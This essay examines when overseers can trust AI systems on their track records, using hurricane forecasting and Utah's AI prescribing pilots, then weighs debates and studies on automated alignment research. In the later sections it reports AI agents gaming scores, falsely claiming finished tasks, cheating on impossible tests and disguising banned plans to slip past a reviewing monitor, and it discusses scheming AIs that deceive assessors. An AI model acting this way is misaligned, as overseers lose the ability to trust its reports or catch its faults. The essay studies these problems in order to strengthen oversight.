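An overseer who cannot follow an AI's reasoning or check its answer by computer may still defer to the AI because it has usually been right. US hurricane forecasters have relied partly on an AI model in this way for two seasons. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments and doctors check less of its work as its record grows.

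### DeepMind's forecasts and the official ones

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's path and strength up to five days ahead. Its forecasters have long compared physics-based models, which use supercomputers to solve equations for the motion and heat of the air. Google DeepMind's model instead learns patterns from past weather. The NHC began using AI models in late June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models' forecasts.

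Forecasters use DeepMind's hurricane model because it has done well, although they cannot check a forecast by following how the model reached it. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry says forecasters don't know why such a model gets a forecast right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, finds this a little uncomfortable.

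*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the NHC's own figures for 2025. The table shows the average distance, in nautical miles, between a storm's forecast position and its actual position.

| Time ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
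| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days but slightly larger at five. In the eastern Pacific, its error was 27% smaller at four days, its largest advantage there, and 22% smaller at five. Its forecasts of storm strength were roughly as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern Pacific.

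The model kept its lead on storm paths the following year. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by early September 2026 its track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that over many storms the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any single model. That may still be true of consistency, but the NHC's own figures show that DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones.

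Forecasters can see DeepMind's prediction before they write the official forecast, and if they had copied it every time, they would have matched its accuracy. They don't, partly because a model's forecast can swing back and forth from one run to the next. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, were more accurate overall than the official ones but at first jumped around far more. Lowry explains that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials cannot order an evacuation and cancel it every six hours. That choice may account for some of the gap in the table.

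They also blend DeepMind's forecast with others, which helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models' predictions of how far east a storm will go have typical errors of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors. Their average has a typical error of

$$\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If the two models' errors are 70 and 90 miles and uncorrelated, the average of their forecasts is off by 57 miles. If the correlation is 0.8, the average is off by 76 miles, and the forecaster would do better using the first model alone.

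Blending also makes a forecast worse when most of the models are wrong in the same direction. Before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, the physics-based models favoured a landfall farther west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi, and at least a day too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours (Lowry 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). But the NHC's blend predicted Isaias's strength more accurately.

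### Why this record deserves trust

People can tell within five days whether a hurricane forecast was right, without understanding how it was made. After each storm, the National Hurricane Center determines the storm's path and scores every forecast against it. It compares models only on the same storms at the same times, so skipping hard forecasts doesn't give a model an advantage.

The NHC also allows for how hard the season was. Its baseline is a simple model that uses only a storm's recent motion and the way past storms behaved. If the baseline's average error is $e_b$ and a forecast's is $e_f$, the forecast's skill is

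$$s = 100 \times \frac{e_b-e_f}{e_b}$$

The baseline's three-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed by 293.5 nautical miles in 2025. Measured against that baseline, DeepMind's forecasts had a skill of 77% and the official forecasts 72%.

Most important, a weather model cannot move a hurricane or alter the satellite pictures and aircraft measurements that show where it went. An AI that defends a network, by contrast, might disable the alarm.

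However, the 103 forecasts in the three-day Atlantic comparison for 2025 are weaker evidence than 103 independent forecasts would be, because they come from about a dozen storms at most. A model that gets the winds steering a storm wrong will probably make several bad forecasts in a row. If each storm supplied ten forecasts and errors within a storm had a correlation of 0.5, the 103 forecasts would be worth about 19 independent ones by the formula for raters who share working conditions. A second good season in several ocean basins therefore adds a great deal to the evidence.

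### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Nolla Health's AI can give a patient a first prescription for acne from a short list of skin treatments, without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) describes three stages of physician review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

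The first stage is ordinary evaluation, since a doctor judges each prescription before the patient gets it. By the third stage, most patients receive a prescription that no doctor has judged, and the state relies on the AI's record. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the arrangement to 12 months and specifies that the state does not endorse the technology. It also provides for outside auditors to check the company's statistics and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm its AI causes.

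How much would a perfect record show? If the AI makes a serious error with probability $p$ in each case, independently, it gets through $n$ cases without one with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 cases without an error, the bound is about 3%, and after 500 it is about 0.6%. An AI that made a serious error in an average of one case in 100 would have a 37% chance of making none in the first 100 cases, but less than a 1% chance of making none in all 500. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 cases without an error. At 1,000 patients a week, that would take almost six years.

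The bound applies only to errors that the physician notices. If she notices a share $d$ of them, it becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

so a reviewer who misses half the errors can rule out only rates above about 1.2% after 500 cases. If there is a kind of error that she never notices, the record places no limit on it. This is an important difference from hurricanes. The storm corrects the forecasters, while in Utah the early record consists of doctors' opinions of the AI's decisions. It can contain a doctor's blind spots, and it will not show that the AI is better than the doctor, because a better decision that she disagrees with counts as an error.

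The weekly sample matters most if the AI gets worse. Suppose that after a software update 2% of its prescriptions are wrong. It writes 1,000 a week, and a physician checks 20. The chance that the week's sample contains at least one wrong prescription is

$$1-0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

so on average it takes three weeks for one to turn up, and about 60 patients get a wrong prescription in that time. If the physician checked 100 a week, the chance would be 87%. For an acne cream this may be acceptable, since most mistakes would do little damage. The same sample would be far too small for a drug that can stop the heart.

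Utah had already allowed another company, Doctronic, to renew prescriptions by AI. According to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards. If all 1,250 went well, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.24%. But the pilot covers nearly 200 medications, so an even split would give each about six patients. Six good results for a drug would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. The pooled figure is useful only to the extent that success with one drug predicts success with another.

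In April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) responded to a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. It pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good reason to continue the first stage, but not to move on to the next. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI's decisions generally matched the physicians'. The sample was small, though, and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. The state has since begun an independent review.

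### What it costs to check every case

It may seem safest to have a person approve everything. But a reviewer can replace a right answer with a wrong one as well as the reverse. If the AI is right with probability $a$, and she corrects a share $c$ of its mistakes and wrongly overrules a share $f$ of its right answers, the final answers are right with probability

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

Suppose an overseer corrects 60% of an AI's mistakes and overrules 5% of its right answers. She would raise the accuracy of an AI that is right 80% of the time to 88%, but lower that of an AI that is right 95% of the time to about 93%. Her corrections lower accuracy once the AI is right more than about 92% of the time. Her review might still be worthwhile then if the mistakes she catches are the dangerous ones.

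Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to improve on the better of the two when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was better. Losses were typical on decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something went better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems were much weaker than today's, and many of the people had little practice with them.

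Ethan Goh and colleagues found something similar in a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial by the same group, GPT-4 did help doctors decide how to treat patients. About 46 doctors used it, and they scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Neither trial involved real patients.

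A compromise is to review only the cases in which the AI is likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed soon after a scan. The AI gave a verdict with a stated confidence, and a rule decided which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. But reaching a target of 76% required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. An overseer who wants to defer selectively therefore needs to know which cases the AI tends to get wrong, as well as how often it is wrong.

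Programmers seem to move away from approving each step as they gain experience with a coding agent. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them had apparently switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The reason might be well-founded trust or the fatigue that makes overseers careless, and it isn't possible to tell which from usage figures. Also, people who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

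### Judging whom to trust

Christiano's agent Arthur could relay DeepMind's forecast even if its overseer, Hugh, would have predicted a different track for the hurricane, just as it could have played whatever move AlphaGo recommended. The forecast's accuracy comes from the training DeepMind did, and Hugh only decides to use the forecast.

However, Hugh still makes that decision, so Arthur's choice of adviser can be no better than Hugh's judgment of advisers. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but according to Lowry, its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a guess based on typical past storms. If Hugh had looked only at the tracks and then trusted the European model on strength too, Arthur would have issued bad forecasts with Hugh's approval. To avoid this, Hugh would have had to know that skill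 at one task need not carry over to another, and to check the model's record on strength.

The AI is therefore limited by the overseer's ability to assess records rather than by the overseer's knowledge of meteorology. This is a large improvement here, because comparing forecast errors is far easier than forecasting. Someone who has no idea why a storm turns north can still see that an error of 66.5 is smaller than one of 81.4. The improvement would be smaller if judging the record took as much expertise as judging the action. For example, it usually takes another doctor to decide whether a doctor's past diagnoses were right.

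A record can also show what share of unfamiliar plans turn out well, a number missing from the case for MONA. But higher stakes require a longer record. If a failure does 10,000 times as much harm as a success does good, deferring to the AI is worthwhile only when fewer than about 1 plan in 10,000 fails, and showing that takes about 30,000 successes in a row.

### When past success is a bad guide

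The network defender in Wei Dai's example reasons the same way when she keeps whatever leaves her imperfect detector silent. Christiano had argued that an overseer who makes her own sophisticated decisions understands why they work. Dai replied that this conflicts with Christiano's view that overseers often have to rely on past success, since someone who does so doesn't always know why her decisions work. Dai's point applies to anyone protecting her own network, with or without an AI. It also means that keeping later results out of an agent's training, as MONA does, is not a complete defence, because the overseer may approve an action today based on misleading results from last year.

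A longer record can make this worse. Suppose the defender has 1,000 possible defences. Of these, 990 are genuine, but in any given week each has a 10% chance of letting through an attack that she detects. The other ten only blind the detector. She keeps only the defences with a perfect record.

| Weeks of testing | Genuine defences left | Defences that blind the detector | Share of the survivors that are useless |
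|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 345 | 10 | 3% |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 66% |
| 100 | almost none | 10 | over 99% |

The more perfect weeks she demands, the more likely it is that the defences she ends up trusting have fooled her. She needs a second source of evidence that the defences can't affect, such as an outside company that looks for her stolen data. Hurricane forecasters already have such evidence, because people in a city know whether a hurricane has hit it.

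Even an honest record provides little evidence about rare events. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest total for any year. If DeepMind's model had handled all three well, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such storms would still be 63%. At three a year, it would take 33 years to see 100 of them. Failures on these storms would kill the most people, but a model's average over all storms can look excellent without showing whether it handles these well. Dan Brown, the NHC's director of operations, told AFP that specialists are now more important than ever, partly because they examine live aircraft and satellite data on a storm's structure, eNCA reported. For a storm unlike any in the model's record, their judgment of the storm itself may be the best evidence available.

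Climate change is also making hurricanes stronger, wetter and slower, so a model trained on past decades will have to forecast more storms unlike those in its training data. The models change even faster. Lowry told Meszaros that developers update AI weather models within months or even weeks, whereas they update physics-based models once a year at best. Each update may improve the model, but the existing record is then that of an older version. The NHC can test a new version on past storms before relying on it. A company whose AI prescribes drugs can rerun old cases too, but it cannot find out how the patients would have responded to a different prescription.

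Some failures never enter the record. If the AI prescribes an acne cream for a rash that isn't acne, the patient may give up on the cream and see a dermatologist elsewhere, and the company may count the case as a success. If the AI wrongly turns a patient away, a sample of its prescriptions will not include her. A doctor could find both kinds of failure by following up with a random sample of everyone who consulted the AI, though at some expense. For an AI that chooses which research to pursue, such a check is often impossible, because no one learns what the rejected projects would have found.

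## Automated alignment research: whether work people can check is enough

An AI that acted only on what its overseer could evaluate, and never relied on her deferring to it, could not do any work she was unable to judge even with help. How much people would lose depends on what they want from advanced AI and how they would check that they got it.

People check medicines and materials by testing them. A doctor can approve a drug without knowing why it works if patients who take it recover more often than patients who take a placebo. The overseer still needs judgment to choose what to test. If an AI proposes 1,000 molecules and hospitals can run ten trials, she may leave the best drug untested for years. But a bad choice usually wastes only one trial, and she learns from the result that the choice was bad.

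In software and mathematics, an overseer can test a program on examples or have Lean check a proof she hasn't read. She then only has to judge whether the tests or the theorem cover what she wants.

Strategy, philosophy and safety assessments depend mainly on judgment. A government that chooses one way of dealing with a rival never finds out how the alternative would have gone, and no experiment can settle whether an ethical argument is sound.

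The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly distinguishes three kinds of research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). "Number-go-up" work aims to improve a clear score, normal science relies on experiments or mathematics, and conceptual research relies mostly on thinking. He thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism.

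Much of what people hope for from AI, such as cures, stronger materials and better software, can be checked by trial or test, so an AI confined to checkable work could probably deliver a large part of it. But someone first has to decide whether the AI is safe to use, and nobody can settle that by giving a possibly dangerous AI the chance to do serious harm. Alignment research is therefore the hard case for the idea that checkable work is enough.

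### The case for starting with what people can check

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, proposed in 2022 that people need not solve alignment by themselves and could build an AI capable enough to speed up alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. He argued that it is easier to tell whether an idea is promising than to come up with one, so researchers could have an AI suggest a hundred ideas, or a million, and pursue the best. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that for many tasks, including alignment research, evaluating work is easier than producing it.

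Leike was more optimistic by January 2026. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that Anthropic's models became much better behaved during 2025, judging by automated audits. In these audits, one AI puts a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can avoid only by harming people, and another AI judges what the model does. But Leike describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand the models' work. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 looking for better ways to oversee hard tasks that lack clear criteria for success, and had made little progress.

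He thinks automated research can go ahead anyway, because researchers have learned to measure progress in many areas of alignment. One measure is the performance gap recovered, on which nine Claude agents reached 0.97. He also thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence directly if they can build an AI that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust to continue the work. He expects them to understand what this AI does, because it would be working at a human level in their own field.

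Some decisions, such as which project to pursue, require what researchers call taste, and Leike accepts that nobody knows how to evaluate taste reliably. He suggests letting AIs try many things, filtering the findings and having the AIs replicate the most interesting ones. He adds that such decisions take up very little of researchers' time. But they may still matter a lot, because a decision that takes an hour can determine what a team does for a year.

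Carlsmith's plan also starts with work that people can check. Developers would first automate experimental research, then use it to find better ways of evaluating everything else. Automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on debate, for example, or on how an AI trained on easy tasks behaves on hard ones. By the time people needed an AI's help with conceptual questions, they would have better reason to trust its answers.

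People could judge either the research itself or the process that produced it, including the AI's training and its behaviour on other tasks. Judging the process is a form of deference, but it rests on experiments as well as a track record. Carlsmith doubts that helpers can make up for every gap in an overseer's knowledge. For instance, he thinks it would be hard to help ordinary crowdworkers evaluate new research in string theory.

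He is somewhat reassured that companies in every field will want to solve such problems, because they too need to evaluate AI's work. However, research on making AI more capable has many clear scores to improve, so developers may automate it before they can automate the parts of safety research that lack such scores.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth on checking

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the idea that people could check an AI's most important work. He focuses on "pivotal acts", actions drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. If people cannot already carry out such an act, he argues, an AI's plan for it must use facts about the world that they don't know, so they cannot work out all its consequences. If they could foresee every effect of the plan, the AI would have to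 be much weaker than people in that field. He concludes that no output powerful enough to save the world is also "humanly checkable".

Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence's plan to an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. They could study the whole design and still not see why cold air would come out, because it relies on physical laws they don't know. But they could switch it on and feel the cold air, so his argument is strongest for plans that nobody can safely try first.

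An important part of the disagreement is therefore whether people will get to try things first. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, fewer people now expect to have to get alignment right on the first attempt, because AI has advanced in smaller steps than some had feared and researchers can fix problems along the way. Yudkowsky still fears there won't be enough time.

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity. But he thinks it is probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, to claim that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. In his view, checking is much easier than inventing in virtually every field of research and development. A new training method is also easier to check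 than a plan to save the world, since people can take the method apart and try it on small models.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, traces most of his differences with Christiano to this belief about checking. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) writes that if he thoroughly researched a random thing he had bought for his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or carpet, he would expect to find that it was bad in some way he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to improve. Companies have little reason to fix faults that don't affect what people buy. He expects alignment research delegated to AI to have similar unnoticed faults, because the people delegating it don't know what to pay attention to.

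He also uses the example of air conditioners. Someone who switches on a portable model with a single hose feels cold air and may be satisfied. But the hose blows air out of the house, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. From trying the machine, the person can tell that it cools, but not how much of the cooling it wastes.

A reader replied that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features rather than faults. Wentworth's refrigerator presumably keeps his food cold, even if a better one was possible. Alignment research with faults of that size would still be very useful. His argument is more worrying where a single unnoticed fault could cause a disaster, such as when people assess whether to use a new AI.

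Wentworth and Christiano had already argued about alignment research in 2022, in response to Leike's proposal. Wentworth pointed out that only a small fraction of the proposals that look good are good, so an AI that searches for what reviewers like will mostly find bad ones. Christiano replied that the same argument applies to people writing proposals, yet they sometimes write good ones. Wentworth answered that people can examine their own reasoning as they write, while an AI might give a convincing account of reasoning it never did.

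Christiano agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short. In a long review, with well-informed critics looking for flaws, he expects good work to soon become the easier way to win approval, at least for many kinds of work. He placed alignment research between mathematics, where checking is far easier than inventing, and subjects that depend on complicated judgments. This is more cautious than his general claim about research and development, and it is compatible with Wentworth being right about some parts of alignment.

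### Why AI errors may be harder to find

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, described how automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AI doing it had no wish to deceive anyone. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the estimate is high enough, developers put that AI to work, and it helps assess its successor.

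Parts of this work are crisp, meaning that experts can agree on whether the result is right, as with code for an experiment. Other parts are fuzzy, though some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For instance, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, although they would struggle to define a bus. The institute is concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one that nobody can safely test in the same way.

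Scientists have often misjudged such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and the theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Their mistake caused no disaster before they corrected it. But if researchers wrongly judge an AI to be safe, developers might deploy it before anyone discovers the error.

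Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's may be harder to find. The most important is probably optimisation pressure. Training an AI on reviewers' approval removes the errors they notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose an agent begins with 80 errors that reviewers would notice and 20 that they wouldn't, and training removes 70 of the 80. It now makes 30 errors instead of 100, but reviewers would miss two-thirds of them instead of one-fifth.

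AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow, as in Christiano's particle accelerator example.

The other two reasons concern the evidence as a whole. Agents that share weights and training are likely to make related mistakes. They can also produce far more research than people can, which makes the connections between studies harder to trace and leaves reviewers less time for each study.

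This is mainly an argument rather than a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. These tests show that models make serious errors on hard tasks, but because people caught these failures, they don't measure how many errors go unnoticed.

The fuzzy work may also be impossible to separate from the crisp work. A reader of *Alignment is not solved* pointed out that an agent writing code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns are worth reporting. A task that looks crisp can therefore involve dozens of small judgments, and nobody has time to check them all.

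### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading.

Suppose that before reading the papers, an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI is scheming. Each paper would correctly clear an honest AI and would miss a scheming one half the time. If $m$ is the chance that all the papers would miss a scheming AI, then after they all find nothing wrong, the probability that it is scheming is

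$$P = \frac{0.2\,m}{0.2\,m+0.8}$$

If the papers are independent, $m = 0.5^{n}$ for $n$ papers. With ten papers, the chance that the AI is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory doesn't hold for a scheming AI, in which case every paper misses it. When the theory does hold, each paper independently misses a scheming AI 37.5% of the time. Each paper still misses half the time overall, because $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.375 = 0.5$. But now

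$$m = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.375^{n}$$

| Papers that find nothing wrong | Chance of scheming if papers are independent | Chance of scheming if papers share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4.8% |
| 20 | under 0.0001% | 4.8% |

An overseer who treats ten papers as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of almost 200. More papers of the same kind will hardly help, because the risk never falls below about 4.8%. The same problem affects Leike's suggestion of having AIs replicate interesting results. Repeating an experiment guards against accidental errors, but agents that share the mistaken theory will repeat the mistake.

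The overseer could correct the calculation if she knew about the shared theory and how likely it was to fail. Some connections between studies are easy to find, such as a technique that two papers share, but others may be unknown to everyone. These connections can also change suddenly. For example, if a new AI learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

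Debate and amplification don't yet solve this, because the overseer still has to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related. Asking an agent to select a few key papers would make that easier, but the overseer would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead produce a few new studies designed to capture what all the research found. Another agent would test them by trying to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. People could then read these studies closely, but if the original research was built on a false theory, a good summary of it would still contain that theory.

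### Claude agents against 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows how much AI can do when researchers choose tasks that avoid most of these difficulties. In the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

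They chose these failures partly because public tests for them existed and because human researchers' time was limiting progress. They also considered the work relatively safe to automate, and cited Bowkis and colleagues to explain why. Tests chosen in advance would decide whether a method worked, so the agents couldn't succeed just by producing research that looked good to a person. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, describes the judge as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". That is a little too strong, because people chose the tests and AI models graded some of them.

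Five agents worked on each failure at once, sharing results on a forum. They could train a small model with each method for about 30 minutes on one processor, but couldn't use a stronger model's answers as training data. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method covered, a measure similar to the performance gap recovered for a student model. They combined the results from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero, so an agent couldn't make up for ignoring one test by doing very well on the others. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

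For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further study also worked on larger models, and mostly continued to work when another AI questioned the trained model in open-ended conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

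The contest favoured the agents, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck may have raised it. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the contest as evidence that agents can supply promising methods on a scale people cannot match, rather than as a direct comparison.

A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. A few agents disguised banned plans to get them past the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the caught attempts became a method the study reported, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

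Chen and colleagues then tried something closer to Leike's plan, in which an existing AI helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet's winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

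This is good evidence for Leike's claim that AI can already make progress on problems people know how to measure. But it doesn't help with a failure nobody has thought to test for, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of tests also matters a lot, since the gains didn't carry over when agents worked on only one test. So people still used their judgment, but to choose the tests rather than to review each method.

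The same model did much worse at open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments on each. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rated the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

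Two papers are a small sample, the authors knew that an AI had written the work, and stronger models have come out since. For now, though, the result is mildly reassuring about oversight, because the experts easily saw that the papers were poor. The problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe begins when the papers are good enough to convince experts.

### Testing whether people still understand

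People can only catch errors in research they examine. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI's work may overwhelm them long before the work becomes too difficult to understand. It cites a report from Anthropic that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026. Here, "led" means that the AI completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result, whether or not the person understands it.

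Evidence from open-source AI projects suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Among contributions with no sign of AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%, but reviewers' comments per line fell by more than half even on these. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since longer code doesn't always contain more to discuss. Still, people can evidently read less closely while the rate of formal review holds steady.

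Under the remedy proposed in October 2026, independent auditors would select a piece of research and question the team responsible for it at short notice. Without help from AI, the team would have to explain the research design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions, and show that they had examined the results with care. They would not have to explain a neural network's inner workings beyond what the field already understands. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team could show that they understood it.

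If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The auditors would therefore notice a general loss of understanding quickly, but might miss a few badly understood projects.

An audit like this would help enforce Christiano's condition that an overseer may not take an AI's word without an explanation. It could reveal that a team had approved work it never examined. But it tests only whether people understand the research. A team could explain all ten papers in the earlier example perfectly and still believe the false theory behind them. The proposal is also untested, and companies would be reluctant to stop work while their rivals continued.

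### What would count as evidence

Leike and Carlsmith can cite measured progress, and each step of their plan should produce more. If automated researchers kept finding methods that worked on hidden tests and stronger models, that would support the first half of the plan. Support for the second half would require evidence that checkable research makes people better at judging fuzzy questions. Anthropic's lack of progress on fuzzy tasks in 2025 is evidence against the second half, though not decisive.

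Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could supply this evidence. Agents could work on research problems that people have solved but the agents haven't seen, so researchers would know the right conclusions. Non-experts could judge work that experts can reliably assess, with and without AI help. Agents could also forecast sets of related events, which would directly test whether they combine correlated evidence well. Finally, one team could have an agent hide errors in a large body of research, and a second team could try to find them with AI help. If the second team found nearly all of them, the institute's worry would be less pressing.

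Wentworth says his view is easy to test in principle, but that the test would take a lot of detailed research into many different things. Someone could choose a random sample of finished alignment studies, have experts spend months on each, and count the important faults that ordinary review had missed. A low count would support Christiano. Wentworth thinks Christiano is almost certainly wrong about how easy checking is, but he sees a significant chance that people will successfully delegate most alignment work to AI.

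Yudkowsky would be much harder to persuade with experiments. He argues that an AI that understands its situation can deceive people, including about how capable it is, by choosing what to show them. On this view, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about such an AI, and success with today's models may not carry over to it. An AI would directly refute his claim if it produced a plan that was powerful enough to make the world safe and that people could fully check before acting on it. Christiano's reply suggests that AI will instead make a series of smaller contributions, each of which people can check and use to prepare for the next.
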